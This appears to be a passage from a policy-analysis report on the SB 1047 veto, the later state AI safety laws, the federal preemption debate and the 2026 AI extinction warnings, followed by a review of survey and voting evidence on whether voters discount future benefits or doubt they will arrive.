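Some of these classifications are debatable. Newsom wanted the law to rest on better evidence, for example, and a looser reading that counted his objection would raise the first total to four. The texts also overlap, since Lofgren wrote or co-wrote two of them and four of the other letters cite her or her House colleagues. The three earliest letters, from Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA and Lofgren writing alone, object to a stricter draft. Amendments in mid-August removed that draft's criminal penalties for false statements and its new regulatory agency.

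### Unproven danger and ineffective law

NetChoice and its co-signers called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. In her first letter, Lofgren made a similar point about the lack of scientific evidence. But a demand for real examples of mass casualties can only be met after a disaster. Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. He wanted evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, which researchers can collect before a disaster.

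More opponents doubted that the law would work. Newsom thought that regulating only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. It is hard to satisfy both complaints, because covering smaller models would broaden the law, while easing the standards for basic uses would narrow it.

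Lofgren and Eshoo pointed out that a developer in another state could release a model that California restricted, and Californians could download it. They expected the bill to do very little to stop anyone building a weapon, and preferred federal controls on the physical materials. SIIA and CTA predicted that the bill would make people less safe by driving them to foreign models. Others said that nobody yet knew how to test whether a model was safe. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes a letter in which a Meta executive accused Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, of requiring companies to meet standards that did not exist.

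Doubt about the danger and doubt that a law would reduce it both lower the law's expected benefit. If SB 1047 had cost $1 billion a year, then on Shulman and Thornley's figures each year of the law would have had to cut the risk of catastrophe by only 0.8 to 1.5 in a million to justify the cost, depending on the discount rate. But Andreessen Horowitz put the bill's benefits to California at "essentially nil". If that was right, the law would not have been worth its cost at any discount rate, even if catastrophe was likely. Better evidence that safety plans and audits prevent accidents might have answered this objection, but better evidence of danger would not have.

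### Costs and who should regulate

All nine texts objected to the burdens, usually lost innovation rather than paperwork. Six warned that developers would leave California or stop releasing models there. NVCA added that the state had a budget deficit and relied on capital gains taxes, so even a small exodus of AI startups could hurt its revenue. Several opponents were particularly worried about open models, which anyone can download and modify, because their developers could have been liable for what strangers did with them. Roll Call (2024) quotes a letter in which eight California Democrats in Congress called it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users do with their products.

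None of the nine estimated the bill's cost in dollars or how much risk it would remove, so opponents had no figures to discount.

OpenAI's letter made the strongest case that only the federal government should regulate powerful AI. OpenAI supported the bill's aim of safe development and did not dispute the risk. It argued that federal agencies had more expertise on weapons and national security, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. Newsom disagreed, and thought California might well have to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing.

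### What people leave out of a public letter

These are the reasons opponents stated, and people who write to a governor choose the ones most likely to persuade. No politician gains by writing that deaths in 2050 matter less than deaths today, so the absence of that argument is weak evidence that nobody was thinking it.

Lofgren came closest to discounting the future when she complained that the bill neglected harms "faced by Californians today", such as discrimination and misinformation. But those harms are better documented as well as nearer, so she may have prioritized them out of either impatience or respect for evidence. Her list of neglected harms also includes AI's environmental impacts, which counts against impatience because much of the damage from carbon emissions comes decades later. Newsom had signed a law in 2022 committing California to carbon neutrality by 2045. Both seem willing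 to accept costs now for distant benefits when they trust the science, although climate policies also bring some immediate benefits, such as cleaner air.

A politician can also be impatient for career reasons. Newsom's final term ends in January 2027, a little over two years after the veto. If a catastrophe is equally likely in each of the 20 years after the veto, only about a ninth of the risk falls before he leaves office. A governor who cared only about what happened in office would count only that ninth, whereas a planner using a 7% discount rate would still count more than half of the total. The cost of companies leaving the state, however, could come before the next budget. The veto message doesn't show that Newsom reasoned this way, but a governor who did would be unlikely to say so.

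### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how California should regulate the most advanced models. Wiener then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

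| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | required | not required | not required |
| Outside audits | every year | none | none |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
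| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new laws answered several objections to SB 1047. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which exempts startups. Companies write their own safety plans, so they can't object that the state has set an impossible standard. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 writes into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The release also cites the companies' own reports of worrying jumps in their models' capabilities, which makes the danger harder to dismiss as theoretical.

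It is unclear which objection had mattered most to Newsom, because by the time he changed his mind, the evidence of danger had grown and the proposed burden on companies had shrunk. New York's RAISE Act is a little more informative. As first passed, it would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul had the same evidence about AI's dangers as the legislators but still insisted on a weaker law, which suggests that the cost to companies, or the wish to match California, influenced her more than doubt about the risk.

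### The fight over state laws

The argument about which level of government should act has grown since 2024. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged California to align its rules with emerging international standards and avoid duplicating them. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which already covered much of what California was considering.

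In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In a letter to Senate leaders from Rep. Matsui's office, California Democrats objected that the ban would freeze consumer protections while AI kept changing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. When Republicans tried again that autumn, Matsui (2025) opposed attaching a ban to the annual defence bill or using broadband funding to pressure states. In December President Trump signed an order that threatened some of the states' broadband funding and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

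Later federal proposals offered more in return for overriding the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would override state laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

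In a September draft, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The duty resembles the one in SB 1047, but the blocking power goes beyond anything California proposed. The draft would also override state AI laws. If the people who said in 2024 that they objected only to a state acting alone support it, their objection was probably sincere.

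Opponents had also assumed that federal action was coming. In a statement welcoming the 2024 veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were both making progress on AI (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Two years later, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). But at the end of September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Voters already see those costs on their bills, so the choice fits preferences for present problems and for proven ones.

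### The warnings of September 2026

That September, Congress also heard a new kind of warning. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time senior people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public.

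*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior AI developers tended to be more worried. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the government's AI testing centre, also saw a meaningful risk. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

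Discounting does little to reduce a forecast like Hubinger's. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces it to the equivalent of about 7%. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was far lower, at 0.03%, even though it covered the longer period to 2050. A critic who wanted to reject the warning therefore had to dispute the forecast or the people who made it.

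In *The Big Whine*, the economist Baker (2026) criticises Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of AI companies who had voiced fears of human extinction. He argues that a fertiliser company would stop making its product if it found that the product could kill millions, so AI companies that fear extinction should close. He grants that AI might conceivably destroy humanity but thinks a nuclear war started by President Trump is much more likely.

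Baker suspects that the AI companies are really worried about smaller disasters, such as an AI that wipes out a bank's records or takes over a city's traffic lights. Lawsuits after such a disaster could bankrupt them, and he expects them to ask for legal protection. He adds that by talking about extinction, the companies advertise their technology to investors before selling shares to the public, and may win subsidies.

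The fertiliser comparison leaves out competition. If one AI company closed, its rivals would keep building much the same thing, so its owners would lose a fortune and might make the world only slightly safer. They could therefore be frightened and still carry on. Baker's financial argument also applies less well to Coxon, who left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. But a chief executive gives up nothing by warning of extinction, so Baker is right to treat such statements with caution.

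Some opponents also accuse large companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) claims that AI firms use unproven extinction warnings to get such rules. The dispute over SB 1047 fits this theory poorly, because OpenAI and Meta both opposed the bill even though it applied only to the most expensive models. Anthropic's position fits better, since it wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

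In the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), Duncan Weldon noted the same suspicion about share sales, then discussed the danger that overpriced AI investments pose to the economy. In *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), Brookings put both questions to scholars from across the think tank. The questions are separate, because someone can take the threat seriously and still doubt that a particular law would prevent it, as Newsom did.

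### Doubt, impatience or competition

Doubt about the probability of catastrophe appears in only three of the nine texts objecting to SB 1047. If it were the main obstacle, it should appear in most of them, and it should weaken when credible insiders raise their estimates. The Senate draft became public within a week of Coxon's resignation, which is too soon for the warnings to explain a bill of that kind. Lawmakers' failure to act before the elections doesn't rule out doubt, since they may not have believed the warnings.

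Impatience is harder to find, partly because nobody admits to it. People who dismiss AI risk as too speculative may sometimes be unwilling to accept burdens now for something that will matter after the next election. The SB 1047 debate offers little evidence of this, and the climate records of Newsom and Lofgren are evidence against it.

Competition has more support, since three of the nine texts name China as a rival and two more warn that the bill would weaken American technological leadership. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in companies that the bill might burden. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that had more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Financial interest explains why these opponents would resist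 a costly law whatever they thought of the risk, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

One government's restraint benefits everyone, as asteroid defence does, so even a government with no ties to the AI industry may leave restraint to others. California has about one in 200 of the world's people. If a state law lowered the risk of human extinction, a governor who counted only Californians would ignore more than 99% of the lives saved. Discounting at 7% a year removes less, about 74% of the weight of a catastrophe 20 years away.

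VandeHei and Allen describe AI companies that go at full speed while practically begging for regulation or a global pause, because each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. Doubt about the risk does little to explain this behavior. Among legislators, the record of SB 1047 suggests that worries about the economy and doubts about whether the law would work mattered at least as much as doubt about the danger. Those worries are also partly about competition, since a law that only drove developers elsewhere would cost money without preventing any harm.

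Researchers could test these explanations by asking legislators about the same law and the same probability of disaster, but dating the disaster to 2030 for some and 2050 for others. If support fell sharply for the later date, impatience would explain some of the opposition. They could also vary whether China had agreed to matching rules that inspectors could verify. If competition is the main obstacle, many opponents should support the law when there is such an agreement, even if their estimates of the risk stay the same. A recorded vote on the Senate draft would also help, especially if members from places with no AI industry voted differently from those whose voters work in it.

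## Whether voters discount future benefits or doubt they will arrive

If legislators neglect later dangers, it may be because they need votes and voters neglect those dangers too. Political scientists long assumed that voters care little about benefits that arrive after the next election, but few had tested this. In 2008, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked Americans about a pension reform and varied how soon its benefits would arrive. They concluded in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012) that people prefer earlier benefits, but largely because they doubt that later ones will arrive.

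### A pension reform with three dates

The reform concerned Social Security, the American public pension. Respondents read that the programme would run short of money, which would force large tax rises and benefit cuts ($300 a year each in some versions). A smaller tax rise and benefit cut now would build up enough savings to prevent this. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied whether the shortage would come in 5, 10 or 40 years.

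*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008) reports that average support for the reform was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first wave of the survey, which covered 1,067 adults. Support was 0.05 lower when the benefits were ten years away than when they were five years away, and 0.10 lower when they were 40 years away. The 0.10 drop is about the size of the gap between people with and without a college degree.

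This is a small drop for 35 years of extra delay. When the benefit stayed the same size, the reform returned about 15% a year if the shortage was five years away and 2% if it was 40 years away, so someone with a 7% discount rate should have accepted the first offer and refused the second. But respondents don't seem to have been thinking about returns. In other versions of the survey, Jacobs and Matthews made the later benefits larger to keep the return at 2.9%, and support still fell with delay by about as much. We therefore can't convert the drop in support into an annual discount rate.

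Many respondents also didn't believe the date they were given. Half of those who read that the shortage was 40 years away estimated that it would come within 20 years.

### Impatience or doubt

Jacobs and Matthews compared people who trusted the government with people who didn't, to separate impatience from doubt. Among respondents who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay for the reform was 18 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefits were 40 years away rather than five. Among those who thought it wasted less, the delay made no detectable difference, whereas impatience alone would have lowered willingness to pay in both groups.

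Jacobs and Matthews couldn't assign trust at random, so the two groups they compared may have differed in other ways. The result was also clear for only one of three questions about trust, and only when they asked people whether they would be willing to pay the costs. That trust question fits the theory best, since it concerns how well the government uses money, but testing several combinations makes it more likely to find a result by chance.

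Jacobs and Matthews also told some respondents that experts agreed the plan would work. In the first wave, this barely changed how likely people thought success was, and it didn't reduce the effect of delay. But *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013), a summary written after the full study, reports that the reassurance shrank the effect of delay significantly. Overall, support was nearly 20% higher for benefits five years away than for benefits 40 years away. Jacobs and Matthews attribute most of this gap to doubts that the plan would succeed and that later politicians would spend the money as promised. They found little evidence of impatience.

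Doubt of this kind adds to a person's apparent discount rate, just as the extinction hazard does. Suppose voters think there is a 5% chance each year that the government will abandon a programme. They would then give a benefit five years away a 77% chance of arriving, and one 40 years away a 13% chance. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out that the standard survey questions about patience tend to mix up attitudes to delay with attitudes to risk.

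The distinction matters because a government can't do much about voters' impatience, but it can change who makes the promise. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods*, describe three later experiments. In one, they asked Americans about raising the petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than if Congress would. Among conservatives, naming local governments instead of Congress doubled support. Putting the revenue in a fund legally reserved for one purpose also raised support for several kinds of public investment. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials had little effect on support.

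If this applies to AI, voters who accept the danger may still oppose a safety programme because they expect the government to waste the money. Most opponents of SB 1047 similarly doubted that the law would work. A reserved fund for safety research might reassure these voters more than an independent regulator would.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

How people vote is better evidence than what they say in surveys. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences.

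Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Yet preparedness was an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total. The $7 figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, so further projects might achieve less. The $15 total assumes a 4% discount rate and defences that wear out at 6% a year. At a 7% discount rate, the total falls to about $11, and at 2% it rises to about $20. The benefits of preparedness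 far exceed its cost at any official discount rate, but voters gave presidents no credit for it.

Healy and Malhotra call these voters myopic but doubt that ordinary short-sightedness explains the result. Relief won about as many votes when the researchers counted three years of spending as when they counted only the last year before an election. That test shows that voters remember earlier spending, but it is weak evidence of how they value future benefits. Better evidence is that relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters may simply reward money they receive themselves, and almost no preparedness spending goes directly to individuals.

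Other researchers are more optimistic about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. WashU (2021) reports that Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino traced opposition to preparedness spending to poor information about its advantages over relief. However, people who want better flood defences may still not base their vote for president on them.

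### How five years can be too far away

Suppose a disaster is five years away and the next election is in two. A planner gives the disaster 91% of its full weight at a 2% discount rate and 71% at 7%. A politician who cares only about winning that election gives it no weight at either rate unless voters reward prevention in advance, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that they don't.

Passing a safety law may lose a politician votes overall, even if the disaster it guards against could happen before the next election. Suppose a law would lose a governor one percentage point of the vote but lower the chance of a disaster before the election from 2% to 1%, and a disaster would lose the governor 30 points. The law would then save 0.3 points on average and lose one. To break even, it would have to cut the risk by more than three percentage points. If the law works, voters see its costs but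 not the disaster it prevented.

Few politicians care only about votes, because they also care about their reputations, their parties and the public. But to the extent that they follow votes, a government could cut its official discount rate to zero without changing their behaviour. Making prevention visible might help more. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave grants to 57 communities under a programme called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

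A recent disaster also makes prevention more popular, at least for a while. A year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won 64% of the vote, with large majorities in areas that most of the work wouldn't protect.

So far, AI gives politicians only a weak incentive to act. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, written in May 2026, cites January polling in which AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue, but notes that it had not reached Americans' top 20 issues. The resignations and warnings that September may have raised its ranking.

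### Why AI may differ from pensions and floods

People know what a smaller pension or a flooded house would mean for them. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so voters are likely to doubt the danger itself as well as the government's promise to reduce it. Jacobs and Matthews's respondents had much less reason to doubt that Social Security faced a shortage.

The costs differ too, since pension reform takes money directly from voters while AI safety rules mostly burden companies. Delay mattered more to Jacobs and Matthews's respondents when a question drew attention to their own costs, so it might matter less for AI rules. It could matter more if voters came to see those rules as slowing new medicines or pay raises.

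Politicians can win votes by sending relief after a flood, which gives them a reason to neglect flood defences. Human extinction would leave no voters to reward relief or punish neglect, so the comparison works better for smaller AI disasters, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, after which the government could compensate victims and voters could blame it.

Both sets of evidence are also American and fairly old. Trust in government has changed since 2008, as have government finances. Survey respondents give up nothing when they answer.

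### Telling people when AI will arrive

The closest AI equivalent of Jacobs and Matthews's experiment is about jobs. In a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that experts expected AI to replace workers in many occupations by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried, or more willing to support retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the forecasts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change views on policy.

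At a 7% discount rate, job losses in 2026 should count ten times as much as the same losses in 2060, so the lack of any difference in policy support looks like evidence against discounting. But people may also have found the 2026 forecast harder to believe, which could have cancelled out the effect of the earlier date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, and that Menon and Zhang thought this forecast might have seemed more credible.

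Many people expect powerful AI to come late or not at all. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, found that only 28% of respondents expected AGI, mostly in more than 20 years, and warns that such doubts could lead to too little investment in safety. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of these dangers, asks Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. About a third include AI.

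Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed people various accounts of AI's dangers in experiments with more than 10,000 participants. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, participants worried more about job loss, bias and disinformation than about threats to humanity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised people most and those about existential risk least. Trippenbach and several co-authors have a practical interest in which messages work, because they work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues. In both studies, the topics that drew stronger responses were both nearer in time and easier to believe, so impatience and doubt could explain the results equally well.

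A persuasive case can change people's estimates of the danger. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject before the event, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. Afterwards, the median estimate was 70%, assuming AI development continued unimpeded, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. But the audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and people can more easily agree that something is a priority than pay for it.

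### Varying the date and the probability together

No published experiment appears to vary both the date and the probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers could do so by describing the same safety programme, at the same cost to each taxpayer, to four groups. Each group would be told that the programme would halve a danger, but with a different combination of date (5 or 25 years away) and probability (1% or 10%).

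Comparing a small near-term risk with a larger, more distant one would be most informative. The table shows how much each should count at different discount rates, expressed as the equivalent chance of a catastrophe today.

| Discount rate | 1% chance, 5 years away | 10% chance, 25 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 3% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| 7% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 12% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

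At any official discount rate, the larger, later risk deserves more money. Respondents who would pay more to reduce the smaller, nearer one would be acting as if they had a discount rate above 12%. If support barely differed between the two dates but rose sharply with the probability, doubt that the benefits will arrive would be a more important obstacle than discounting.

The researchers would also have to ask respondents what date and probability they believed after reading the description, because many of Jacobs and Matthews's respondents rejected the date they were given. If half the descriptions named a trusted agency and the other half named Congress, the researchers could see how much of any remaining effect of delay came from doubt about the government. About 130 people for each version would probably be enough to detect an effect of delay as large as the one in the pension survey.

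Researchers could also vary whether the programme is described as protecting people alive today or future generations, which the AI message studies don't compare. A climate experiment suggests they should measure support for the policy as well as sympathy. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents a factual report, an AI-written letter in the voice of a future person, or a similar letter in the voice of their own future child. Both letters increased concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity.
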